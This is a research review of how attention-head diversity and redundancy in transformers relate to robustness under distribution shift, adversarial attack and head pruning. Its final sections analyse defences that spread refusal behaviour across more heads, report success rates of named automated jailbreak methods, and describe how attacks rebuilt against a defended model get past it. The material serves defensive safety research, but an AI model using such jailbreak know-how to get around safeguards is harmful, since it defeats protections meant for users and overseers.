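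Besides the collages, Nicolicioiu and colleagues used Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto landscapes. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and about 95% of the training images show the bird on its usual background. The shifted test images break that link. In half of the experiments, they also removed all heads but one at test time and kept the head that did best on labelled validation images from the shifted data:

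| training | heads used | accuracy, no shift | accuracy, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | all | 96.55 ± 0.22 | 83.37 ± 0.44 |
| with penalty | all | 96.99 ± 0.11 | 83.87 ± 0.79 |
| ordinary | best one | 96.50 ± 0.58 | 85.70 ± 1.64 |
| with penalty | best one | 96.99 ± 0.12 | 87.96 ± 0.14 |

With all heads in use, the penalty has very little effect. Accuracy on shifted images rose by 0.5 points, which is less than the reported uncertainty, and accuracy without a shift rose by nearly as much. The effect was larger on the collages, where accuracy under shift was 56.9% with ordinary training, between 62% and 64% with either the penalty or head selection alone, and 70.1% with both.

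The best results depend on head selection, which is hard to use in practice because it requires labelled examples of the shift. These examples effectively reveal which shortcut to remove, so Nicolicioiu and colleagues call the results an upper bound. They also used accuracy on shifted validation images to choose every model's training settings. The models with a penalty had one more setting to tune, the penalty's weight, which may have given them a small advantage even without head selection.

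The experiments give stronger evidence of specialisation. On collages in which digit and vehicle were unrelated, most heads trained with the penalty could predict one of the two but not both. With ordinary training, many heads carried information about both. This explains why selecting one head works better after diverse training, since it discards more of the shortcut and less of the useful information.

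In principle, perpendicular gradients could also help against an attacker, because their sum is shorter than that of parallel gradients of the same lengths, as in the theory of ensembles above. But the penalty doesn't limit the gradients' lengths, so training could undo the benefit by making them longer. Nicolicioiu and colleagues ran no adversarial attacks, so we don't know whether the penalty makes the model more robust to them.

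### Heads with fixed directions

A designer can also build head diversity into the model instead of training with a penalty. *LookHere* (Fuller, Kyrollos and colleagues, 2024) gave eight of the twelve heads in each layer a fixed direction, such as up or lower left. Each of these heads lets a token attend only to patches in that direction, and more weakly to those further away. The other four heads can attend anywhere. The heads' attention maps differed more than in ordinary models, as measured by a version of the Jensen–Shannon divergence for many distributions.

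They trained each of ten designs, three of them with directed heads, under eight combinations of training settings. The table gives averages over the eight runs for one directed design and two competing designs. The attack is a single gradient step that changes each pixel by one grey level, and the last column counts a prediction as correct if the true class is among the model's top five.

| design | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | under attack |
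|---|---|---|---|---|
| distance only (2D-ALiBi) | 77.3% | 7.3% | 24.4% | 53.7% |
| rotated queries and keys (2D-RoPE) | 78.4% | 8.8% | 28.6% | 57.2% |
| directed heads, 180° view | 80.0% | 10.5% | 28.9% | 62.6% |

Fuller and colleagues suggest that head diversity may explain the better result under attack. Chance is unlikely to explain it, given the eight runs, but there are other possible explanations. One is that ordinary accuracy also rose. On ImageNet-R, the directed design and 2D-RoPE both keep about 36% of their ordinary accuracy, so the gain on that dataset is no larger than one would expect from the rise in ordinary accuracy.

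The comparison with 2D-ALiBi does not separate the effect of diverse heads from the effect of information about direction. Fuller and colleagues describe 2D-ALiBi as equivalent to their design without the directional masks. It gives the model only the distance between two patches, while the masks also supply the direction, which an image classifier can use whether or not its heads are diverse. A fairer control would give every head information about direction and let it attend to every patch.

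The attack was also weak. With changes of three grey levels, even 2D-ALiBi kept 40% top-five accuracy without training to resist attacks. An iterative attack would probably have reduced all the designs' accuracy much further and might have changed their ranking.

### Penalties on layers, and other methods without a robustness test

A limited search in October 2026 found no experiment that trains a transformer's layers to differ from one another and then measures robustness. *The Principle of Diversity* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) comes closest, penalising similarity between tokens, heads, weights and layers. Its penalty across layers compares a token's vector in one layer with its vector in another, so it affects the layers' attention maps only indirectly.

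Chen and colleagues argue that perpendicular attention maps limit how sharply a model's output can respond to its input, which should make the model more robust. But they measured only accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. For DeiT-Small, a 12-layer transformer, combining all the penalties with a previously published training loss on mixed images raised accuracy from 79.78% to 80.61%. Adding the penalty across layers to the penalty within layers contributed 0.31 points, and the penalty on heads added 0.10. A 24-layer version gained more, 1.76 points, perhaps because deeper models have more redundancy to remove. One of the penalties they tried uses the log determinant of a Gram matrix, but they applied it to weights and token vectors, not attention maps.

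More diverse heads don't always improve classification. In *Training Vision Transformers to Focus*, Nozawa, Lin and Ng (2026) took a model that learns from unlabelled pictures and trained its heads to specialise in different regions. They selected the heads that attended most to a random box in a picture, and trained the model's output from those heads to match a teacher model's output for the box alone. A second loss did the same for everything outside the box. The attention maps then separated objects from their background better, with the overlap score on ImageNet pictures rising from 63.7% to 67.3%, but accuracy with a linear classifier fell from 82.6% to 81.8%. The researchers suggest that focusing on one large object near the centre helps on ImageNet. Their main experiments didn't test robustness to corruptions, other shifts or attacks.

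*CARE* pairs its penalty on similar heads with a second penalty that sharpens the attention of the most responsive heads. If a model trained this way were more robust, it would be unclear whether diversity or sharpness was responsible.

### Attacks aimed at attention

Guo and colleagues' main experiments don't include adversarial attacks either. ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs, so it doesn't test robustness to such attacks. ADL's gains are therefore evidence only about robustness to corruption and distribution shift.

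The patch attack by Lovisotto and colleagues would be a natural test of ADL, since it draws attention towards one small square, the pattern that ADL penalises. ADL could make the attack harder. But it averages redundancy over all layers, so a model with a low penalty can still have one layer whose attention is easy to redirect, and one layer may be enough for an attacker. When Lovisotto and colleagues targeted only the first layer of ViT-B, its accuracy fell to 0.0%, and when they targeted only the second, it fell to 39.1%.

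There is also some evidence that adversarial training makes attention more diverse. *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (2022) compares the last-layer heads of a small image transformer after ordinary and adversarial training. After ordinary training, most of the attention maps were sparse and similar to one another. After adversarial training, the heads attended to different parts of the image and different objects in it, although the training included no penalty to encourage this. The comparison rests on a few example images, but it suggests that diverse attention in a robust model may be a result of adversarial training rather than the cause of the robustness. Ponnock later tested directly whether diversity improves robustness by training models with ADL at several strengths and comparing their robustness at equal accuracy.

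## A pre-registered test of cause and effect

Guo and colleagues found that models trained with a diversity penalty were more robust, but this leaves open whether the fall in redundancy caused the gain. A stronger test would vary the penalty's weight, measure how far redundancy falls at each weight, and compare the robustness of equally accurate models. A literature search in October 2026 found one study that does all of this, a single-author preprint by Ponnock from August 2026. Before training any models, he predicted that diversifying their attention would make them more robust. The penalty lowered redundancy as intended, but it had no detectable effect on robustness.

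### Copying a teacher's attention

Ponnock's experiment builds on attention transfer, which Li, Tian and colleagues (2024) introduced in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers* to find out what a model gains from pretraining. (This is a different group from the one that trained translation heads to disagree.) Pretraining could teach a model which features to extract from each image patch, or which patches should exchange information. To separate the two, Li, Tian and colleagues gave a randomly initialised student only the attention maps of a pretrained teacher. In one version, the teacher runs alongside the student and supplies its maps directly. In the other, attention distillation, the student computes its own maps and a term in the training loss pulls them towards the teacher's.

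The teacher was a masked autoencoder, a model that learns by filling in hidden patches of photographs. Distilling its attention gave the same ImageNet accuracy as fine-tuning all of its weights, but lower accuracy on four test sets with a distribution shift:

| test set | trained from scratch | attention distilled | all weights fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 83.0% | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| ImageNet-A | 32.0% | 54.3% | 56.5% |
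| ImageNet-R | 51.9% | 56.8% | 59.6% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 38.0% | 42.9% | 45.2% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 72.4% | 75.9% | 76.4% |

Li and colleagues concluded that attention maps account for only part of the robustness that pretraining provides and that the pretrained features probably supply the rest, but they did not test the second claim. Ponnock considered whether the copied attention was instead overfocused, in which case diversifying it would narrow the gap.

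### The students and the registered plan

Ponnock used ViT-S, which has about a fourteenth as many parameters, and ImageNet-100, which has about a tenth as much data. He used the same student models as in the earlier comparison of sharpness and redundancy. They were trained from scratch, fine-tuned from a masked autoencoder, or distilled from its attention, with three random seeds for each method.

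He tested them on the same four shifted sets. The robustness score is the average of four ratios, each the accuracy on one shifted set divided by ordinary accuracy. One "point" of robustness is 0.01. The four sets count equally, although ImageNet-A covers only 15 of the 100 classes and ImageNet-R only 19.

Before training, Ponnock set three predictions, a stopping rule for each run, and a threshold of 0.01 for the robustness gap. He later changed parts of the plan and lists the changes in an appendix. The most important change made comparisons at equal accuracy the main test of the diversity penalty. He adopted it after seeing how much stopping times varied, but before training any model with the penalty. The registration is in the project's own records, and the paper does not point to a public, dated copy, so readers have to trust his account of the order of events.

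### A gap that depended on training time

The stopping rule ended a run when validation accuracy had gone 25 epochs without improving by at least 0.1 percentage points. (An epoch is one pass through the training data.) The distilled students stopped at very different times, although only their random seeds differed. Ponnock then reran all three for the full 300 epochs. The table shows how far they trailed the fine-tuned students in robustness:

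| seed | epoch at which the rule stopped training | gap at that point | gap after 300 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 145 | 0.0575 | 0.0044 |
| 1 | 220 | 0.0323 | 0.0013 |
| 2 | 290 | 0.0181 | 0.0110 |

Most of the gap therefore came from stopping early. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was scheduled to fall gradually until epoch 300. When the rule stopped seed 0, the learning rate was still at 59% of its peak. The remaining epochs raised that student's accuracy by 6.0 percentage points and its robustness by 5.3 points. Seed 2 had only ten epochs left and gained 0.3 points in accuracy and 0.7 in robustness. The reruns matched the original runs exactly at all 131 evaluations they had in common, so the gains came from the extra training and not from random variation between runs.

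The attention maps had settled long before this. In seed 0, cross-row redundancy reached its final value by epoch 24 and then stayed within 0.002 of it, while robustness was still rising near epoch 300. Because the attention structure hardly changed after epoch 24, it can't explain why most of the gap disappeared.

Ponnock concludes that robustness matures later than accuracy, but this depends on the definition of robustness. Suppose a student improves from 80% to 90% on ordinary images and from 40% to 50% on shifted ones. Its ratio of shifted to ordinary accuracy rises from 0.50 to 0.56. But if other models with 90% ordinary accuracy typically reach 52% on the shifted images, the student has fallen below the trend. When Ponnock measured robustness against such a trend, the correlation between robustness and stopping time changed from 0.98 to between −0.56 and −0.85. Both definitions rank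 models of equal ordinary accuracy in the same order, so comparing such models avoids the problem.

The gaps after 300 epochs were small overall, but they differed between test sets. Fine-tuned students still led on ImageNet-A by 2.5 to 3.8 points, while distilled students led on ImageNet-R. On ImageNet-C's artificially corrupted images, the fully trained distilled students scored 0.707 to 0.712, compared with 0.755 for a fine-tuned student and 0.722 for one trained from scratch. Longer training therefore did not close the gap on corrupted images, although the fine-tuned and from-scratch scores come from one run each.

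It is also unclear whether training time explains the gap that Li and colleagues found. Ponnock suggests that training their larger students for longer would shrink it. Those students completed their planned schedule of 200 epochs, so the gap was not caused by stopping training early. Testing Ponnock's suggestion would require a run with a longer schedule.

### Raising the penalty in steps

For the causal test, Ponnock added Guo and colleagues' ADL to the distillation loss at four weights:

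$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + 36\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ADL}}, \qquad \lambda \in \{0.1,\ 0.3,\ 1,\ 3\}$$

Because he had saved every model at five-epoch intervals, he could compare a student trained with ADL to one trained without it at moments when both were about equally accurate. He did this in two ways. One used a separate accuracy level for each pair with the same seed, and the other used 82.48% for every model. The table gives averages over the three seeds. The "when stopped" column is calculated from his published scores and compares the students as the stopping rule left them, with no matching for accuracy:

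| ADL weight | change in redundancy | change in robustness when stopped | at each pair's own accuracy | at 82.48% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.0025 | +0.2 points | −0.29 points | −0.57 points |
| 0.3 | −0.0038 | +3.0 points | +0.75 points | +0.82 points |
| 1 | −0.0100 | +2.0 points | +0.23 points | −0.37 points |
| 3 | −0.0247 | +2.5 points | −0.03 points | −0.55 points |

At equal accuracy, every average change is smaller than one point, and there is no upward trend as the weight rises. The gains in the "when stopped" column, 2 to 3 points at any weight from 0.3 up, seem to support Ponnock's prediction, but many of the students with ADL had trained for longer.

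The ADL penalty had few side effects that could have hidden a benefit. Row entropy changed by at most 0.015, compared with a difference of 0.53 between distilled and fine-tuned students, so attention sharpness stayed almost constant. The penalty did not reduce accuracy either. Students that completed 300 epochs reached 88.2% to 88.6% with it and 87.9% to 88.5% without it.

### How much the null result rules out

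Three seeds are too few to detect a small effect. At the highest weight, the changes at each pair's own accuracy were +1.7, −1.6 and −0.1 points. The average is close to 0, but its 95% interval extends about 4.1 points either way. Narrowing that interval to one point either way would take about 13 seeds, if the spread between seeds stayed the same. Across all the weights and both comparisons, the intervals extend between 2.6 and 7.7 points either way.

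Ponnock argues that a real effect would still have moved the averages steadily as the weight rose. This argument has some merit, because all four weights are compared with the same students without ADL, and those students cause much of the scatter. At 82.48% accuracy, the student without ADL for seed 2 was unusually robust, which made all four students compared with it look worse. Comparing the highest ADL weight directly with the lowest avoids this problem and gives differences of only +0.12, −0.15 and +0.10 points for the three seeds. This close agreement is partly luck, since the differences range from −1.8 to +2.5 points when each pair is compared at its own accuracy. The data are evidence against a large benefit from this change in redundancy, but a benefit of a point or two remains possible.

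The changes in redundancy were also small. The largest was a fall of about 5%, from about 0.468 to 0.444, which Ponnock correctly describes as half the difference between distilled and fine-tuned students. The distillation term had at least twelve times the weight of ADL and kept the students' attention maps close to the teacher's. Even at the highest ADL weight, the average cosine similarity between a student's maps and the teacher's was 0.99.

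ADL also widened the gap in redundancy between the distilled students and the fine-tuned ones, whose attention was already more redundant. The fine-tuned students were more robust than the distilled ones when the stopping rule ended training, and about equally robust after full schedules. If redundancy were the main cause of poor robustness, they should have been less robust. Ponnock did not test the effect of increasing redundancy.

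Li and colleagues tried an extreme version of that, though they measured only accuracy. They replaced every row of each of the teacher's maps with the average row, so that all tokens attended to the same places, and then copied the maps. ImageNet accuracy fell from 85.1% to 79.9%, which is worse than training from scratch. Giving every head in a layer the same averaged map reduced accuracy less, to 82.2%. Removing all differences between rows clearly hurts accuracy, so Ponnock's result should not be extended far beyond the narrow range he tested.

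The result also doesn't extend to other kinds of diversity. ADL compares the rows within each head, and the distillation term tied each head to the corresponding head of the teacher, so the heads had little freedom to become more different from one another. Ponnock ran no adversarial attacks, so the result doesn't show whether diversity helps against an attacker. All the evidence comes from one teacher, one small architecture and one dataset.

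### Does it contradict the earlier gains from ADL?

The null result is compatible with the gains that Guo and colleagues reported. Expressed as ratios to ordinary ImageNet accuracy, their gains from ADL alone are 1.3 to 2.8 points on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, which is within Ponnock's interval of 4.1 points either way.

Their models could also change more, because no teacher constrained the attention maps. ADL alone produced diagonal maps, and the heads became much less alike in the model that combined ADL with their pooling module. If either change caused the gain in robustness, Ponnock's design would have prevented most of that change. Early stopping can't explain their gains, since they trained all their models for 300 epochs.

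There is less evidence on corruptions, where Guo and colleagues saw some of their clearest gains. Ponnock tested only two ADL students on ImageNet-C. They scored 0.710 with a weight of 1 and 0.695 with a weight of 3, about the same as or slightly below the fully trained students without ADL. These scores show no sign of a benefit, but they come from one run at each weight, and at least one of the two runs had not completed its training schedule.

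ADL may well make a model more robust, but Ponnock's result makes it look less likely that lower row redundancy alone is the reason.

### Features, architecture and when copying attention fails

Like Li and colleagues, Ponnock proposes that the student copies the attention faithfully but has to develop robust features by itself. He reached this explanation by ruling out others and did not measure the features. He also cites *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) as independent support, on the grounds that its results also show that faithfully copied attention does not guarantee a capable student.

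Qin and colleagues tested attention transfer with 20 teachers from 11 families of image models. It worked for seven families, including masked autoencoders. For the other four, students did worse than models trained from scratch, by up to 5.1 percentage points. Students of DINOv2, one of those four families, were also 2.5 to 3.2 points less accurate than the scratch model on the four shifted test sets. Training for five times as long did not reverse the failures, so they were not caused by stopping too soon, unlike most of Ponnock's gap.

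Some teachers appear to fail because their architecture doesn't match the student's. DINOv2, for example, contains LayerScale, a set of learned factors that scale each layer's output, and the standard student lacks it. Distillation left the standard student 1.5 points below the same architecture trained from scratch, but a student with randomly initialized LayerScale gained 10.2 points over its own from-scratch baseline. The quality of the teacher's maps did not predict success. Qin and colleagues scored how well the maps located the main object in an image, and a DINOv2 teacher that failed scored higher (69.8%) than a DeiT teacher that succeeded (51.6%).

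This supports Ponnock's warning against judging a model by how good its attention maps look. It supports his account of features less strongly, because the failed distillations did not copy the attention faithfully. The students matched their teachers' attention closely in the early layers but diverged sharply in the last three. Once the missing components were added, the students matched in every layer and the benefit returned.

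Another experiment by Qin and colleagues fits his account better. They initialised a student with only some of a teacher's weights and then trained all of it. With DINOv2 as the teacher, copying the attention weights lowered accuracy by 1.6 points, while copying the weights that process each token separately raised it by 3.9. With DeiT, which transfers well, copying the attention weights raised accuracy by 5.7 points and copying the per-token weights raised it by 11.7. Much of the benefit of pretraining therefore comes from outside attention, at least for accuracy on ordinary images. If the same holds for robustness, a penalty on what the heads respond to, like the gradient penalty of Nicolicioiu and colleagues, would be a more natural choice than a penalty on the rows of attention maps.

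## Evidence from removing heads and layers

Removal studies take heads or layers out of a trained model and test whether the model can still do what those parts did. A model needs redundancy to tolerate the loss of heads, which means several heads can do the same job. Redundancy is different from diversity of attention patterns, where heads attend to different tokens. A model can have either one without the other, and increasing one can reduce the other.

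### Redundant heads can look different

Comparing two heads' attention maps does not show whether the model needs both heads. In the review "The plot was dull and the acting was wooden", one head might attend to "dull" and another to "wooden", with both passing on that the review is negative. Their maps are completely different, but the model can lose either head and still classify the review correctly. The two heads might instead both attend to "dull", with one passing on that the word is negative and the other that it is an adjective. Their maps would then be identical, but losing either head would remove information that the other does not supply.

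*Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization* (2019) found that a model does not necessarily need a head that has a distinctive pattern. The researchers could remove 34 of a summarization model's 64 heads without much loss of quality, including one that they could easily interpret as responding to locations. In the smaller model, however, removing any one of six of the 30 remaining heads significantly reduced quality. The remaining heads had become more important because the model had fewer redundant heads.

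Some pruning methods target this redundancy. *NeuroPrune* (2024) removes heads that resemble others in the same layer, often including important ones, because a similar head can take over. *VTrans* (2024) describes the redundant heads in BERT as repetitive, such as those that attend to their own token or spread their attention broadly. Removing near-copies makes the remaining heads more diverse on average, but it also makes the model less robust to losing more heads.

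### How many heads can a model lose?

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed heads from trained models without retraining them. In an English–French translation model, they removed the 96 heads in the encoder, the part that reads the source sentence, one at a time. Only eight removals changed translation quality significantly, and four of those improved it.

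The model could not lose the other 88 heads together without getting much worse. When Michel and colleagues removed heads from the whole model, starting with those they estimated to be least important, they could take out about 20% before quality fell sharply. For BERT, they could remove about 40% on a task that compares pairs of sentences and up to 60% on classifying film reviews.

Testing heads one at a time overstates how many are dispensable because one head can make up for the loss of another. If two heads do the same job, removing either has no effect, so both look unnecessary, but removing both leaves no head to do it. *Complementary Attention Head Pruning for Efficient Transformers* criticises early pruning methods for scoring each head in isolation, which could not account for this overlap.

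The position of a head also matters. Most layers of the translation model worked nearly as well with only their best head. But in the last of the layers that connect the translation to the source sentence, keeping a single head lowered the BLEU score by 13.6 points, from about 36.

This kind of redundancy develops during training, as the model comes to rely on fewer heads. In a smaller translation model, Michel and colleagues found that all heads were about equally important in the first two epochs. From the tenth epoch on, they could remove up to 40% of the heads while the model kept 85% to 90% of its BLEU score.

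Later studies of language models also report that some heads are dispensable and others essential. In *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization* (2025), removing one head often left accuracy unchanged or raised it, but removing a particular head in the first layer reduced performance to almost zero in several tests. The reported gains are probably too high because the paper compares the original model with the best of many removals, which would look like an improvement by chance even if no removal helped.

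The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes such redundancy as a form of robustness, because a model can keep working when individual parts fail. That description is reasonable for this kind of failure. The review also puts the share of heads that BERT can lose with little effect at 70% to 90%, well above the 40% to 60% that Michel and colleagues measured.

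### Tolerating lost layers and tolerating altered images

Bhojanapalli and colleagues ran similar tests on image transformers by removing whole blocks, each containing an attention layer and a network that processes every token separately. They found that any single block except the first could be removed from a trained model without a large drop in accuracy. When they removed several blocks at random, accuracy fell gradually, and larger models lost less accuracy.

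In the same experiments, transformers pre-trained on about 300 million images were more robust to corruptions, artistic renditions and adversarial perturbations than those pre-trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million, but less tolerant of losing layers. Bhojanapalli and colleagues suggest that the models trained on more data may use more of their capacity, which would leave less of it spare. Because tolerance of lost layers and robustness to altered inputs can move in opposite directions, a removal test cannot replace a corruption test or an attack. The results do not show that redundancy harms robustness to altered inputs, since the amount of data affects many things at once.

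Similarity between layers can also be a poor guide to which layers can be removed. In the later blocks, the token vectors changed little on average from one block to the next, but the vector of the special token used for the final prediction changed rapidly. The average wrongly suggests that these blocks do almost nothing, because one token among hundreds has little effect on it.

### Spreading refusals over more heads

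Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, tried to use redundancy to defend against jailbreaks. They studied four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama-2, Llama-3, Qwen and Qwen-2). In each model, refusals of harmful requests depended on a small share of the attention heads, and the model often complied without those heads. Huang and colleagues reasoned that refusals would be harder to get around if more heads could produce them.

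Their method, attention head dropout, removes heads at random during fine-tuning. At each training step, it multiplies each head's output by 0 with probability $\beta$, and otherwise by $1/(1-\beta)$ so that the average size of the output stays the same. When $\beta$ is 0.5, each output is either removed or doubled. If a refusal needed five particular heads to work together, at least one would be missing in 31 of 32 steps on average. The model can then lower its training loss by learning to refuse with whichever heads remain.

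The training objective combines two sets of examples:

$$\min_\theta\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{D_H}\bigl[-\log \pi_{\theta,\beta_1}(y \mid x)\bigr] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{D_B}\bigl[-\log \pi_{\theta,\beta_2}(y \mid x)\bigr]$$

Here $\pi_{\theta,\beta}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$ when head dropout is applied at rate $\beta$. The set $D_H$ contains 256 harmful instructions and $D_B$ contains benign ones, all paired with the original model's replies. Huang and colleagues set $\beta_1$ to 0.5 for the harmful prompts and $\beta_2$ to 0 for the benign ones, so that the model could keep using all its heads on those. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, the benign examples have four times the weight of the harmful ones. After training, dropout is off, so every head is active.

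The harmful replies then rose much more gradually as the researchers removed heads, so refusals did depend less on a few of them. The models also resisted four automated jailbreak methods far better. The table shows the share of replies that another language model judged harmful, before and after fine-tuning:

| model | AutoDAN-GA | AutoDAN-HGA | SI-GCG | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 38% → 0.7% | 71% → 0% | 80% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
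| Llama-3 | 100% → 0% | 100% → 1.3% | 74% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Qwen | 100% → 0% | 100% → 2% | 81% → 0% | 100% → 2% |
| Qwen-2 | 100% → 0.7% | 100% → 21% | 75% → 8% | 100% → 4% |

The published averages and spreads are consistent with three runs of 50 prompts each. A result of 0 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, so the attacks may still work occasionally even where the measured rate is zero. The reductions are still far too large to be due to chance.

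A model could achieve such scores by becoming useless or by refusing everything, so Huang and colleagues checked for both. Across seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming, scores fell in 18 of the 28 comparisons, but the average change was only −0.35 points. The largest drop was 2.5 points, for Llama-2 on science questions. On a set of harmless questions that sound harmful, Llama-2 refused 79% before training and 81% after, while the other three models refused slightly fewer after training.

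These results are about redundancy, and it is unclear what they imply for attention diversity. Head dropout favors heads that can replace one another, which they could do by all attending to the same words. Huang and colleagues did not report whether the attention maps became more or less alike.

### Was it the dropout or the fine-tuning?

Huang and colleagues compare each original model with the same model after fine-tuning with head dropout. Neither the main results nor the appendix includes a model fine-tuned on the same examples with $\beta_1$ set to 0, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from dropout and how much from extra training on refusals. They mention that rates of 0.1 and 0.3 can lead to overfitting and a notable loss of usefulness, but give no figures.

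Fine-tuning can have a large effect without head dropout. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), the source of Huang and colleagues' harmful instructions and general recipe, reduced the success rate of the GCG attack on Llama-2 from 65.6% to 19.0% by changing only the training data. That data included replies that start to comply and then refuse. Huang and colleagues trained on the models' ordinary replies, so this experiment can't replace the missing control, which would be the same fine-tuning without head dropout, but it shows why one is needed.

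In a comparison reported in *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026), ordinary fine-tuning on 120 examples raised the share of attacks that the chat model OpenChat-3.5 rejected from 43% to nearly 100%, but cut the share of harmless requests it answered from 99% to 11%. Huang's models did not break down like this, but the comparison shows that a higher rejection rate after fine-tuning is weak evidence for any particular technique.

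Obidov and colleagues' own defence leaves the model's weights fixed and learns to strengthen or weaken the outputs of selected heads. It rejected the most attacks when it adjusted 20% to 30% of the heads, and fewer when it adjusted more. This suggests that involving more heads does not always help, although how widely refusals are spread is a separate question.

The best available substitute for the missing control comes from *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025). Its method, DeepRefusal, randomly suppresses an internal signal associated with refusal during training, so that the model has to learn to refuse without it. The paper varies the probability of suppression from 0 to 1. These are the results for Llama-3, where the first two columns of percentages are success rates for two attacks:

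| probability of suppression | GCG | CodeAttack | harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 46.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 34% | 14.0% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 22% | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.0% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 2% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0% | 0.4% | 49.5% |

The row for 0 shows the effect of the fine-tuning data alone. Against the original model, GCG succeeded 24% of the time and CodeAttack 87.1%, so the data made the model more vulnerable to GCG and less vulnerable to CodeAttack. Random suppression provided most of the protection against both. This supports the idea that training a model to refuse while parts of it are suppressed makes its refusals more robust.

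DeepRefusal suppresses a signal throughout the network and leaves every head in place, so its results do not show that head dropout works equally well. The model also refused more harmless requests the more often training suppressed the signal, a drawback that Huang and colleagues did not observe. With only 200 test requests, the rise from 20.0% to 28.5% could partly be chance, but the steady increase across all six settings is harder to explain that way. The benefit did not extend to every model. CodeAttack still succeeded against Mistral 73.5% of the time after DeepRefusal training, compared with 86.5% before.

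### Were the attacks rebuilt?

An attack prepared for the original model may fail on the retrained one just because the weights have changed. *Fool's Gold* (2026), a paper on protecting models with public weights, cites the finding that tests of a defence can mislead unless researchers rebuild the attacks against the defended model.

In one of DeepRefusal's tests on Llama-2, the researchers used an attack that manipulates the model's internal activations. The attack never succeeded against the defended model when they prepared it on the original model, but it succeeded 36.9% of the time when they prepared it on the defended model itself.

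Huang and colleagues ran the published code for all four jailbreak methods, but they don't state whether it generated new prompts for the retrained models or reused prompts made for the originals. New prompts would make the test fairly demanding, because head dropout is off during use and there is no vote or other extra component to hide information from an attacker. If the prompts were reused, the low attack success rates could mostly be due to poor transfer between models. "Adaptive" in the results is the name of a published jailbreak method and doesn't mean that anyone designed the attack with head dropout in mind.

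*Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026) reports that removing the heads it had identified as critical did not break safety, but attacking those heads did. This result seems to conflict with the claim that refusals depend on a few heads, although the two studies identified the heads in different ways. A literature search in October 2026 found no independent replication of the head dropout experiments.
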